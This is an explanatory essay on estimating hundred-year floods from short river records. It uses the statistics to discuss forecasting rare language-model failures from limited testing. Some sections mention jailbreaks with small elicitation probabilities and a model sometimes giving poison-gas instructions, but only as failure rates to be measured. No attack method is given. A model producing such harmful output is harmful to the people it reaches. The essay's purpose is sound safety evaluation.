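# Estimating the hundred-year flood from short river records, and what it implies for forecasting rare AI model failures

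## Two problems of estimating what the data have not shown

Hydrologists use flood frequency analysis to estimate how often a river will reach a given flow. Engineers use the results to size bridges, culverts and levees, and planners and insurers use them to decide which land counts as floodplain. These decisions usually depend on floods rarer than any in the river's record, so hydrologists have to extrapolate beyond the data. According to the Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group's *Bulletin 17-B Guidelines for Determining Flood Frequency Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), written for users of the US federal flood guidelines, a typical record covers 20 to 60 years, while the floods of interest occur once every 100 to 500 years on average.

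Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face a similar problem. They can test a model on a few thousand prompts before release, but users will then send it billions. If a failure occurs once in a million answers, developers will almost certainly not see it in testing, but users will almost certainly encounter it.

### Annual peaks and return periods

A streamgage is a station that records the height and flow of a river. Hydrologists keep one number from each year of its record, the annual peak, which is the highest flow of that year. If a town floods at Easter and again on Labor Day, only the larger flood enters the series. The work group argues that leaving out the smaller flood does little harm where the floods are large and the damage lasts, because a second flood in the same year mostly hits things that nobody has yet repaired.

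The annual exceedance probability of a given flow is the chance that a year's peak flow will be higher. The return period, T, is one divided by that probability, and the T-year flood is the flow whose return period is T years. Each year's peak therefore has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the 100-year flood. The US government chose the 100-year flood in the 1960s as the basis of the National Flood Insurance Program, according to *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a public explainer from the US Geological Survey, which runs the country's streamgages.

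The name "hundred-year flood" misleads people. In the work group's list of questions, a friend had told a homeowner who had just been flooded that the next such flood was 99 years off. But each year is close to an independent trial, so a flood last year leaves next year's chance at 1 percent. On the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found that successive "10-year floods" came 4 to 28 years apart over 98 years of record.

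Independence also makes the long-run arithmetic easy. The chance that a river stays below its 100-year flood for one year is 0.99. The chance that it does so for 100 years running is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. That leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one exceedance in a century. In general, the chance of at least one exceedance in L years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^L

which gives 26 percent over a 30-year mortgage and 87 percent over two centuries. When T is large and L equals T, the answer is always close to 63 percent. It makes no difference whether the trials are years or queries: a failure with a one-in-a-million chance on each query has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a million queries.

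### From a record to a frequency curve

A river's true 100-year flood is unknown, so hydrologists estimate it from a frequency curve, a graph of flood size against return period. USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (Bulletin 17C), the federal manual, uses the Moose River at Victory, Vermont, as a worked example. The river's record has 68 annual peaks, from 1947 to 2014.

The first step is to rank the peaks with the largest as number 1. The second is to give each one a return period of (N + 1)/rank, where N is the record length in years. Hydrologists call this value the plotting position, because it fixes where the flood goes on the graph. The top of the Moose River's list looks like this:

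| Rank | Year | Peak (cubic feet per second) | Return period, 69/rank (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1973 | 4,940 | 69 |
| 2 | 1995 | 4,536 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 2014 | 4,250 | 23 |
| 4 | 1987 | 4,180 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 1990 | 3,430 | 13.8 |

The formula (N + 1)/rank is one of several conventions. *Evolution of Methods for Evaluating the Occurrence of Floods* (Benson, 1962) reviews some alternatives. The simplest is N/rank, Hazen's is 2N/(2 × rank − 1), and Beard's gives the highest flood a return period of about 1.44N. For the highest flood in a 50-year record, the return period is 50 years under N/rank, 51 under (N + 1)/rank, 72 under Beard's formula and 100 under Hazen's. By the tenth-ranked flood the formulas nearly agree, all giving 5 years or slightly more. Benson favors (N + 1)/rank because its reciprocal equals the average exceedance probability of floods of that rank, taken over many records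 of N years. It also gives the highest flood a return period close to the length of the record.

The third step is to fit a probability distribution to the points, and the last is to read values off the curve, including the part beyond the last point. The federal manual uses the log-Pearson Type III distribution, which has three parameters and is fitted to the logarithms of the peaks. For the Moose River, which never reached 5,000 cubic feet per second in 68 years, the fitted curve gives a 100-year flood of 4,957 cubic feet per second (with a 95 percent interval of 4,131 to 7,735) and a 500-year flood of 6,313.

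### The Gumbel distribution and the GEV

Ranking only orders the floods already on record, so any estimate beyond the largest of them depends on the distribution the hydrologist chooses. Extreme value theory gives a reason to prefer some distributions over others. As the number of independent draws from a single distribution grows, their suitably rescaled maximum can converge to only one family of distributions, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, if it converges at all. An annual peak is the largest of a year's flows, so the theory seems to fit it well.

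The simplest member is the Gumbel distribution. Under it, the chance that a year's peak stays at or below a flow x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location of the curve and β its spread. Setting this chance equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives the T-year flood:

x_T = μ − β ln(−ln(1 − 1/T))

When T is above about 10, this is very nearly μ + β ln T, so each tenfold increase in return period adds about 2.3β to the size of the flood.

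The Moose River's peaks have a mean of about 2,248 and a standard deviation of about 786. The Gumbel distribution with that mean and standard deviation has μ near 1,894 and β near 613. It gives a 10-year flood of about 3,270, close to the federal method's 3,261. It gives about 4,710 for the 100-year flood and 5,700 for the 500-year flood, while the federal method gives 4,957 and 6,313. The two curves agree in the range where the record contains many floods, but separate at sizes the river has not reached during the record.

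The full GEV adds a third number, the shape parameter ξ:

F(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/β)^(−1/ξ))

x_T = μ + (β/ξ) × ((−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1)

As ξ approaches zero these turn into the Gumbel formulas. With a positive ξ the tail is heavier, and very rare floods grow roughly as T raised to the power ξ, which eventually outruns any logarithm. With a negative ξ the curve flattens towards a ceiling at μ − β/ξ, a flow that no flood can pass. (Many hydrology texts reverse the sign, so that heavy tails are negative.) Holding μ and β at the Moose River's Gumbel values and changing only the shape gives these floods, in cubic feet per second:

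| Shape ξ | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3,010 | 3,740 | 4,190 |
| 0 (Gumbel) | 3,270 | 4,710 | 6,130 |
| +0.2 | 3,640 | 6,520 | 11,030 |

The highest and lowest estimates are about 20 percent apart for the 10-year flood, but for the 1,000-year flood the highest is more than two and a half times the lowest.

Benson doubted that floods meet the conditions of the theory. Daily flows depend on one another, since a high river today usually means a high river tomorrow. A year also has only 365 daily flows, fewer than the theorem requires. And the peaks may have different causes, such as seasonal rain, snowmelt and hurricanes, so that they do not belong to one distribution. The Moose River gives some reason to worry about this last point, since 53 of its 68 peaks came in March, April or May, but the two largest came in July and August.

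The data did not settle which distribution to use either. Benson describes a trial in which about 100 of the longest US records were plotted on several kinds of graph paper, each designed so that floods from one theoretical distribution would fall on a straight line. No one kind of graph paper produced straight lines across the whole country. Benson concluded that choosing a distribution for floods was curve fitting, whatever theory was given to support it. That conclusion is fair when the choice is among three-parameter curves that all pass close to the same few dozen points.

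### What a clean test shows about a model

A model's developer often starts with less information than a hydrologist has. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of queries, for example by giving instructions for making a poison gas. Testers draw m prompts independently from the same mix of queries that users will later send, take one answer to each, and see no failures. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^m. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent, because any higher failure rate would make the result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/m, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

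Medicine has used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation with no complications so far, and said it holds for more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 good outcomes in a row can rule out a complication rate much above 3 percent, but not lower rates.

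For 3,000 clean prompts, the bound is one failure in 1,000 queries, or a million failures over a billion queries. The true number may be far smaller, or zero. The bound is the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably possible, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that in drug regulation the same rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. But a model that fails once in 10,000 queries still has a 74 percent chance of passing a 3,000-prompt test with no failures, and it would then fail about 100,000 times in a billion queries. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion queries, testers would need three billion clean prompts, three times the number of queries they were trying to forecast.

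The hydrologist would be just as limited with only a pass or fail result for each year. If all anyone knew about a levee was that no flood had topped it in 50 years, the same rule would give an upper bound of about 6 percent a year, so the levee might be no higher than the 17-year flood. A streamgage also records the floods that stayed below the top. Fifty years in which the water never came within ten feet of the top would suggest a much lower risk than fifty years with three near misses.

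### Elicitation probability

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a measurement that serves a similar purpose for language models, the elicitation probability of a query. This is the chance that one sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behavior. A model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 99 refusals and then a harmful answer. The most direct way to estimate the probability is to give the model the same query many times and count how often the behavior appears.

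If the model answers each query once, the failure rate p in the 3/m bound is the average elicitation probability over all queries. Neither this average nor a single answer per query shows how the risk is spread across queries. For example, two models might each be tested on 3,000 prompts. The first has an elicitation probability of zero on every prompt, while the second has zero on 2,990 and 2 percent on the other ten. With one answer per prompt, the second model has an 82 percent chance of producing no failures, which would make it indistinguishable from the first. If the ten prompts are typical of the same share of real traffic, the second model would produce about 67,000 failures in a billion queries. Five hundred answers to each prompt would reveal the difference, with around ten failures on each of those ten prompts.

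The case is plausible. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, often below 1 percent, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that seem not to work. A test that records only pass or fail does not capture these small probabilities. Testers who measure them can rank prompts from most to least dangerous, as hydrologists rank annual peaks, and Jones and colleagues' forecasting method uses the prompts at the top of that ranking.

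### The extrapolation ratio

The two problems differ most in their extrapolation ratio, which measures how far the estimate goes beyond the data. For floods, this is the return period divided by the record length, T/N. For models, it is the number of deployment queries divided by the number of sampled prompts, n/m. The ratios are comparable because the T-year flood is the level that one annual peak in T exceeds, and the most dangerous of n queries lies roughly at the level that one query in n exceeds.

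For a 100-year flood estimated from 50 years of peaks, the ratio of return period to record length is 2. In the work group's usual range, floods of 100 to 500 years estimated from records of 20 to 60 years, the ratio runs from under 2 to 25. Benson complained of published reports that went further, estimating 10,000-year floods from less than 50 years of data, a ratio above 200.

Forecasting failures across a billion queries from 3,000 prompts means extrapolating by a factor of about 330,000. To extrapolate a 50-year record by the same factor, a hydrologist would have to estimate the 17-million-year flood. On a Gumbel curve, the 100-year flood is about 0.7β higher than the 50-year flood. The 17-million-year flood is 12.7β higher than the 50-year flood, and the record has no data in that range.

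## What statistical theory says about extending a short record

An estimate of a flood beyond the record can go wrong in three ways. The years on record may have been wetter or drier than usual, which shifts the fitted curve (sampling error). The hydrologist may have fitted the wrong type of curve (choosing the wrong distribution). And an engineer may build to the estimate as though it were the true value (ignoring parameter uncertainty). Floods will then top the structure more often than planned, even if such estimates are right on average.

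Sampling error grows slowly as the estimate extends further beyond the data. The error from choosing the wrong distribution grows much faster, and a longer record helps only by revealing that the choice was wrong.

### Sampling error

Suppose that a river's annual peaks really do follow a Gumbel distribution. A hydrologist fits it by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values of μ and β under which the observed record would have been most probable. With N years of data, the estimate of μ has a variance of about 1.109β²/N, the estimate of β has a variance of about 0.608β²/N, and the covariance between them is about 0.257β²/N. The T-year flood is μ + βy, where

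y = −ln(−ln(1 − 1/T))

Adding up the variances, and counting the covariance twice, gives

variance of the T-year flood = (β²/N)(1.109 + 0.514y + 0.608y²)

Kottegoda (1980), in *Statistical treatment of floods*, gives y as 4.6002 for the 100-year flood. For a million-year flood, y is 13.8.

With 50 years of data, the variance of the estimated 100-year flood is 16.3β²/50. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.57β, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For the million-year flood, the variance is 124.3β²/50 and the standard error is 1.6β. The return period is 10,000 times longer, but the standard error is less than three times as large. It grows this slowly because the y² term dominates the variance for rare floods, which makes the standard error roughly proportional to the logarithm of T.

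The formula makes the estimate look more precise than it is. For the Moose River, with 68 years of data and β near 613, it gives the 100-year flood a standard error of about 300 cubic feet per second. The 95 percent interval around the Gumbel estimate of 4,710 would run from about 4,120 to 5,300. The federal method's interval has almost the same lower end but a much higher upper end, running from 4,131 to 7,735. The third parameter of the log-Pearson Type III distribution controls how sharply the curve bends upwards, and uncertainty about it mostly stretches the interval at the top.

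The GEV's shape parameter has the same effect. *How long should a block be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the general variance matrix for a GEV fitted by maximum likelihood. For a true shape of zero, that matrix gives the estimated shape a standard error of about 0.69/√N, or 0.1 for a 50-year record. Estimating the shape instead of fixing it at zero raises the standard error of the 100-year flood from 0.57β to about 1.0β, and that of the million-year flood from 1.6β to about 9β.

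The errors are lopsided, so "plus or minus 9β" describes them poorly. Overestimating the shape by 0.1 makes the estimate of the million-year flood 16β too high, while underestimating it by 0.1 makes the estimate only 6β too low. Belzile and Davison warn that confidence intervals for return levels are typically highly asymmetric for this reason.

### The wrong distribution

A hydrologist can avoid the uncertainty about the shape by fitting a Gumbel distribution, which assumes that the shape is zero. The table shows how this assumption distorts the estimates if the true shape is 0.1. All values are in units of β, the levels are heights above μ, and the standard errors are for a 50-year record.

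| Return period (years) | Level, shape 0 | Level, shape 0.1 | Error from assuming 0 | Standard error of Gumbel fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 29.8 | 16.0 | 1.6 |

At a return period of 10 years, the error from using the wrong shape is about the same size as the sampling error. At a million years it is ten times as large, and the reported standard error does not reflect it.

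Fifty years of data also can't reliably distinguish a shape of 0.1 from zero. The difference is only one standard error, and it would take about 190 years of record to make it two. The value 0.1 is an illustration; the shapes hydrologists have measured in long records come later.

It is also worth asking the question the other way round. Suppose that an engineer builds a levee to the Gumbel "100-year" level, 4.6β above μ. If the true shape is 0.1, the chance that a year's peak passes this level is

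1 − exp(−(1 + 0.1 × 4.6)^(−10))

or about 2.2 percent. The real return period is about 44.5 years. That's bad, but the levee is still roughly the kind of levee the town paid for. The Gumbel "million-year" level, however, has a real return period of about 5,900 years, so floods pass it about 170 times as often as the engineer believes.

This framing is more useful for language models, since developers want to know how often failures will happen. A developer who made the same mistake of assuming a shape of zero would forecast one event in a million queries and get about 170. Testing enough prompts to get 3,000 observations instead of 50 would cut the sampling error by a factor of nearly eight, but the forecast would still be wrong by a factor of 170 if the developer still assumed a shape of zero.

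In *Application of At-Site Peak-Streamflow Frequency Analyses for Very Low Annual Exceedance Probabilities*, Asquith, Kiang and Cohn (2017) studied how large this problem is for real rivers. They did the work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has to consider floods far rarer than the 100-year flood. They fitted six three-parameter distributions to the logarithms of the annual peaks in two long records, one of 103 peaks on the Raritan River in New Jersey and one of 121 on the Potomac in Maryland. They rejected one of the six, the generalized Pareto, because its upper limit was below floods that had already happened.

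They then compared two quantities. Distribution choice uncertainty is the standard deviation of the estimates from the five remaining distributions. Sampling uncertainty is the standard deviation of the estimate from a single distribution, on the assumption that this distribution is correct. Both are in base-10 logarithms, so 0.3 means a factor of two and 1 means a factor of ten. These are the results for the Raritan:

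| Annual exceedance probability | Range of the five estimates (cubic feet per second) | Distribution choice uncertainty | Sampling uncertainty, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 46,180 to 55,240 | 0.03 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67,090 to 129,800 | 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91,530 to 373,600 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 144,200 to 7,069,000 | 0.70 | 0.24 to 1.49 |

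Asquith and colleagues concluded that sampling uncertainty is larger than the uncertainty from distribution choice down to probabilities of about 1 in 1,000, and smaller from about 1 in 10,000. The result was the same for the Potomac. The crossover comes at a lower probability than in the Gumbel example because all five distributions have a third parameter and were fitted to the same peaks. They therefore agree closely where there are data, and the tail of each is already quite uncertain.

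This finding depends heavily on one distribution, the generalized logistic, which gives the estimate of 7,069,000 cubic feet per second for the one-in-a-million flood. With all five distributions, the estimates differ by a factor of 49. Without the generalized logistic, they differ by a factor of about two, and the uncertainty from the choice of distribution falls from 0.70 to 0.16, which is below the sampling uncertainty of each of the remaining four.

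The generalized logistic has a strange tail. The Raritan drains about 490 square miles above the gauge, so a flow of 7 million cubic feet per second would need about 22 inches of water to run off the whole basin in an hour. The region gets about 43 inches of rain and snow in an average year. But the generalized logistic fits the data from both rivers better than any other three-parameter distribution, so on the statistical evidence it should be the last one to drop. Asquith and colleagues point out that the usual measures of fit mostly reflect the bulk of the data, and that nobody knows how well they work for the far tail. An analyst who rejects the generalized logistic has to do so on physical grounds.

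Extreme value theory favors the GEV, but only when each maximum comes from a long enough block of time. Belzile and Davison show what can happen with short blocks, using 921 daily maximum wind gusts from a weather station in Southern California. The strongest gust was 92 miles per hour. When they fitted the GEV to single days, the forecast for the strongest gust in 50 years went far beyond 92. When they took maxima over longer blocks, the forecasts roughly agreed with one another and were much more moderate. Longer blocks leave fewer maxima to fit, though, so the hydrologist trades a bias of unknown size for a larger sampling error. (They expect the bias to be small as a rule, but "unknowable".)

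Stedinger, Vogel and Foufoula-Georgiou write in their handbook chapter *Frequency Analysis of Extreme Events* that in practice nobody knows the true distribution of floods, and that if somebody did, it would probably have too many parameters to be of much use. The practical task, they say, is to find a simple distribution that gives estimates accurate enough for the problem at hand. This approach is sensible for a bridge designed for the 100-year flood, where the Raritan estimates are within 20 percent of each other, but it helps much less with one-in-a-million events.

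### Building to an uncertain estimate

Suppose the hydrologist has chosen the right distribution and the estimated flood is correct on average. Floods will still overtop a structure built to this estimate more often than planned.

The normal distribution shows why, because it allows an exact answer. The estimate of the level with a 1 percent chance of exceedance each year is the sample mean plus 2.326 sample standard deviations. With 10 years of data, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.63 true standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the yearly chance of exceedance is 4.5 percent, and if it is too high by the same amount, the chance is 0.15 percent. Although these two errors in height cancel out, the average chance of exceedance is 2.3 percent, more than double the target, because a level that is too low adds far more exceedances than a level that is too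 high prevents.

Hydrologists call the average over all the records the river might have produced the expected probability. For normal data it follows from a standard result: next year's value minus the sample mean, divided by the sample standard deviation times √(1 + 1/N), has a Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. The expected probability is therefore the chance that such a variable exceeds z/√(1 + 1/N), where z is 2.326 for a 1 percent level. This gives:

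| Intended probability | Expected probability, 10 years of data | Expected probability, 50 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.7 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.18 percent |
| 1 in a million | 710 in a million | 10 in a million |

With 50 years of data, the 1 percent level is nearly right, but the one-in-a-million level is wrong by a factor of ten, even though the type of distribution is correct and only its mean and standard deviation are uncertain.

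The remedy is to build somewhat higher than the estimate, by an amount that depends on the length of the record. Botto, Ganora and colleagues (2017), in *Technical note*, derive such a correction from costs and benefits. Suppose each extra unit of capacity costs c, and each unit of flow above the capacity does damage d. Another unit of capacity is worth building as long as d times the chance of exceedance is more than c, so the engineer should stop where that chance equals c/d. If d/c is 500, the engineer should build for the 500-year flood.

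When the parameters are uncertain, the engineer has to average the expected damage over all their plausible values. By the same reasoning, the best design is the one whose average chance of exceedance, or expected probability, equals c/d. This design is always higher than the standard estimate.

Computing that average takes a lot of simulation, so Botto and colleagues did it once for many cases and fitted a formula to the results. They generated records of 30 to 100 years from five types of distribution. They then fitted all five types to every record, so that the results include cases where the hydrologist picks the wrong one. The correction, as a percentage of the standard estimate, is

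exp(a₀ + a₁√N + a₂ ln T)

For a fitted GEV, the coefficients are −2.27, −0.3 and 1.11. The correction then adds about 20 percent to the standard estimate of the 500-year flood with 30 years of data, 12 percent with 50 and 8 percent with 70. If the standard estimate from 30 years of data is 1,000 cubic meters per second, the engineer should build for about 1,200. For the 100-year flood with 50 years of data, the correction is 2 percent.

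These numbers are modest, but a town can use them to work out what a longer record is worth. Going from 30 to 70 years of data reduces the capacity it needs by 115 cubic meters per second at the same level of safety. But the formula has two limits. First, the correction depends on the fitted distribution. For the 500-year flood and 50 years of data, it is 8 percent with a generalized logistic and 25 percent with a log-Pearson Type III, and Botto and colleagues say their procedure can't choose between distributions. Second, they fitted the formula to return periods of 50 to 1,000 years, and it is unreliable far outside that range. With a return period of a million years and 50 years of data, the GEV version multiplies the flood by more than 500.

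### Klemes's objection

The hydrologist Vit Klemes argued in *Statistics and Probability* that most of this work was beside the point, because decades of refining estimators had taught hydrologists nothing about the tail. A forecaster who replaces a simple model of a river channel with a complex one can check whether next week's forecasts improve. But when a hydrologist replaces a biased estimator with an unbiased one and fits it to a 20-year record, nobody can tell whether the estimate of the 100-year flood got better or worse, because the record doesn't contain the information needed to judge.

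The statistician P. A. P. Moran agreed with him, writing in 1957 that the form of the flood distribution is a guess and that the part of interest lies well away from the observations. Moran said this difficulty "cannot be overcome by mathematical sleight of hand". Emil Gumbel took the opposite view. "It seems that the rivers know the theory," he said in his last address to engineering hydrologists, which Kottegoda quotes.

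Klemes once tested his opinion on a colleague who had asked him for a set of flood peaks to try out a new regional model, and who wanted only the numbers. Klemes made them up. The model produced a 10,000-year flood of 2.5181, in unknown units, with parameters given to eight decimal places. The colleague noticed some oddities in the data, but no step in the method depended on whether the numbers came from a river.

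Klemes's more serious example is an invented river with 30 to 40 years of record. A flood of 400 cubic meters per second arrives, and the fitted curve rates it as a 10,000-year flood. But if a lake upstream normally holds back the water from part of the basin and lets it through only when full, 400 may be just the 100-year flood, because once the lake fills, the river behaves as if the lake weren't there. If some very high water spills over a low pass into the next valley, 400 may be a million-year flood. The annual peaks on record would look the same in every case, since in those years the lake never filled and the water never reached the pass. Klemes knew of real rivers of both types, in California and on the US-Canada border.

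His argument about estimators is hard to dispute, and the Raritan results support it with real data. Five distributions fit the 103 peaks reasonably well, but their estimates in the far tail differ by a factor of 49, and the best-fitting one implies an absurd amount of runoff.

Klemes goes too far, however, when he calls such models practically unfalsifiable. One estimate on one river is hard to test, but estimates for many rivers can be tested together. A hydrologist who estimates the 100-year flood for 1,000 rivers is predicting that about 10 of them will exceed their estimates in an average year. If an average of 25 a year do so over several decades, the method is wrong. Klemes also accepts crude distributions as an aid to decisions, but objects to people treating the fitted curve as knowledge about floods. He cites a study in which designs based on a normal distribution generally lost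 less money than designs based on the Gumbel and other supposedly better choices.

Most hydrologists would accept his diagnosis. Stedinger and colleagues open their chapter by calling frequency analysis "an information problem". They propose adding information from outside the record, and they repeat three principles from the US National Research Council: substitute space for time, put more structure into the models, and concentrate on the extremes. Klemes was unimpressed by the 1988 report that proposed these principles. Its theoretical chapters began by assuming a random variable with a convenient distribution. Only later chapters raised what he saw as the real question, whether some physical processes matter in very large floods but do not operate in smaller ones.

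Still, outside information can greatly reduce sampling error. Suppose a hydrologist with 50 years of data learned from another source that the GEV's shape is zero. By the formulas for sampling error, the standard error of the 100-year flood would fall from 1.0β to 0.57β. Without knowing the shape, the hydrologist would need a record of about 160 years to get the same precision. For the million-year flood, the equivalent record would be about 1,600 years. No improvement in fitting methods comes close to this gain. Asquith and colleagues found that the choice of method made surprisingly little difference to estimates of the 100-year and 1,000-year floods on both of their rivers.

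In practice nobody learns the shape exactly. Records from similar rivers can narrow it down, to the extent that the rivers really are similar. Floods from before the gauge existed can show whether the curve is roughly right at return periods of several centuries. Knowledge of what caused the floods can show which part of the record is relevant to the tail. On the Raritan, tropical cyclones caused all five of the largest annual peaks, and all five fell between August 19 and September 22. For that river's most extreme floods, how much rain a tropical cyclone can drop on 490 square miles probably matters more than how the other 98 peaks are distributed. Storms that missed the Raritan can help to estimate that rainfall.

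## Sampling experiments and the rules for how many years are enough

Klemes complained that one short record can't show whether its own estimate of the 100-year flood is accurate. Hydrologists can test such estimates by inventing a river whose 100-year flood they know exactly, or by hiding most of a long record and seeing how good an estimate the remaining years give. These experiments give a fairly consistent picture of how large the errors are, but much less support for the usual rules about how many years are enough.

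### Benson's 1,000-year record

Benson ran such an experiment in 1952, and Dalrymple later printed it in *Flood-frequency analyses, Manual of Hydrology* (1960). Benson started from 1,000 invented annual peaks that followed a Gumbel distribution exactly, so they fell on a straight line on extreme-value graph paper. Benson then drew peaks at random to make records of 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, plotted a frequency curve for each, and extended the curves beyond the period of record to test how reliable such extensions are.

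The curves scattered widely around the true line, and Benson noted that even the 100-year records varied more than expected. They vary because only ten of the 1,000 peaks lie above the river's 100-year flood. About a third of all 100-year samples will contain none of the ten, and about a quarter will contain two or more. A hydrologist who has only one sample can't tell how many of the ten it contains.

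Benson's best-known result is that it takes 12 years of record to estimate the mean annual flood to within 25 percent, with 95 percent probability. This flood is easier to estimate than rarer ones because it has a return period of only 2.33 years on a Gumbel curve, so a 12-year record contains about five floods of that size or larger.

The figure also implies that the standard deviation of the peaks on Benson's river was about 0.44 times their mean. For a Gumbel river with that ratio, the variance formula for maximum likelihood shows that estimating rarer floods with the same accuracy takes about 16 years of record for the 10-year flood, 20 for the 50-year flood and 21 for the 100-year flood. These are best cases, because they assume the hydrologist knows the distribution is Gumbel. A hydrologist who also has to estimate the GEV's shape parameter would need nearly 70 years for the 100-year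 flood.

Benson warned that the numbers depend on the assumptions behind the invented river. *Record Length Requirements for Annual Maximum Flood Series* (2010) describes a similar simulation using floods drawn from log-Pearson Type III distributions, in which accuracy fell as the return period and the skew (the lopsidedness of the distribution) increased. So a record that is long enough for one river may be too short for another.

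### Resampling 70-year records

Hu, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity of flood frequency analysis to data record, statistical model, and parameter estimation methods*, did the same with real rivers. They used 175 gauges in six US regions, each with at least 70 years of annual peaks, and left out rivers with a trend in their floods or much human interference. For each gauge, they made 10,000 artificial records of a given length by drawing years at random from the real record, allowing repeats. They fitted the log-Pearson Type III and GEV distributions to each artificial record, using two methods for each distribution. Then they compared the estimates with those the same method gave for 70 years of data.

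The median estimate was about 10 percent off the 70-year value with 20 years of data, about 5 percent off with 30, and close to it from 35 years on. Three of the four methods underestimated it, which makes sense because most short records miss the river's largest floods.

The spread of the estimates took much longer to settle. Hu and colleagues measured it by the interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the estimates. In theory, this width should shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the record length, and it nearly did:

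| Years of data | Extra spread compared with 70 years, as measured | Extra spread predicted by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 to 350 percent | 165 percent |
| 20 | about 100 percent | 87 percent |
| 35 | about 50 percent | 41 percent |
| 50 | under 20 percent | 18 percent |

The GEV fitted by maximum likelihood performed worst, with about 300 percent extra spread in its estimates of the 100-year flood from the shortest records.

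The result for the median describes 10,000 records taken together, but a town has only one, so the result doesn't show that 35 years are enough. Suppose that the Moose River's peaks really followed the Gumbel distribution fitted to them earlier. The median estimate from many 35-year records would then be almost exactly right. But even if a hydrologist picked the right distribution, half of those records would put the 100-year flood more than 6 percent too high or too low, and one in twenty would miss by more than 17 percent.

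The experiment also leaves out some of the error. Each method was judged against its own fit to the 70-year record, so a method with the wrong tail could still score perfectly. Resampling also can't produce a flood larger than any on record. About half of all 70-year records contain no flood above the true 100-year level, and for those rivers none of the 10,000 artificial records contains one either.

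Hydrologists sometimes try to get more information from a short record by using every flood above a threshold, instead of only the largest in each year. Hu and colleagues tested this on 20-year records and found no consistent advantage.

### Halves and quarters of a real record

Another approach is to cut a long record into consecutive pieces, as though the gauge had opened later or closed earlier. Victorov (1971), in *Effect of Period of Record on Flood Prediction*, cut one record into 205 such pieces and found that predictions from different 10-year pieces varied by as much as 59 percent. Victorov worried that the precision of a fitted curve gives people unwarranted confidence in it.

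Rahman, Karim and Rahman (2015), in *Sampling Variability in Flood Frequency Analysis*, found much larger differences in Australia, where floods vary a great deal from year to year. They divided the records of three gauges into halves and quarters. Their longest record, from Brooyar in Queensland, has 102 years. The table shows how far each piece's log-Pearson Type III estimate was from the estimate for the full record, in percent:

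| Piece of the record | 2-year flood | 10-year flood | 100-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half (51 years) | +17 | +1 | −17 |
| Second half (51 years) | −23 | +9 | +25 |
| First quarter | −15 | −12 | −17 |
| Second quarter | +52 | +26 | +19 |
| Third quarter | −6 | −22 | −40 |
| Fourth quarter | −41 | +62 | +326 |

An engineer with only about the last 25 years of data would have estimated the 100-year flood at more than four times the full-record value and the 2-year flood at 41 percent too low. The preceding quarter of the record would have given a 100-year flood 40 percent too low. At the other two gauges, the worst errors from a quarter of the record were overestimates of 152 and 84 percent.

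Rahman and colleagues concluded that the GEV is less sensitive to the choice of years, because its errors at Brooyar ranged only from −42 to +39 percent. This comparison is unfair to the log-Pearson distribution. The GEV's fitting procedure failed on the fourth quarter of the record, so its range excludes that quarter, which produced the 326 percent error.

Even these errors are somewhat too small, because the years being tested make up half of the full record, which pulls the two estimates together. By the usual variance arithmetic, the typical error of a half-record estimate against the river's true hundred-year flood is about 1.4 times its typical difference from the full-record estimate. Australian hydrologists generally use estimates from about 25 years of data to calibrate other models, but Rahman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are not accurate enough for that purpose.

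The tail is unstable because it depends on the skew, which a few large floods can change completely. *Sensitivity analysis of flood frequency to the length of the data*, which covers 15 stations in the Karkheh Basin in Iran, found that longer records generally gave more stable flood estimates and a lower coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The skew varied less systematically with record length, especially in short records.

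### A thousand simulated years on the Meuse

Taylor (2023), in *Exploring Modelling Assumptions and their Impact on Extreme Discharges*, used a much longer, simulated record. A climate model simulated 65 years of present-day weather over the Meuse basin 16 times, from slightly different starting conditions, and a hydrological model converted that weather into 1,040 years of river flow.

At six stations, Taylor compared estimates from 65 years of data with estimates from all 1,040 years. With the full data, the confidence interval for the 100-year flood was 75 to 85 percent narrower for the Gumbel distribution and 70 to 89 percent narrower for the GEV. The square-root rule predicts 75 percent, since 16 times as much data should make the interval a quarter as wide.

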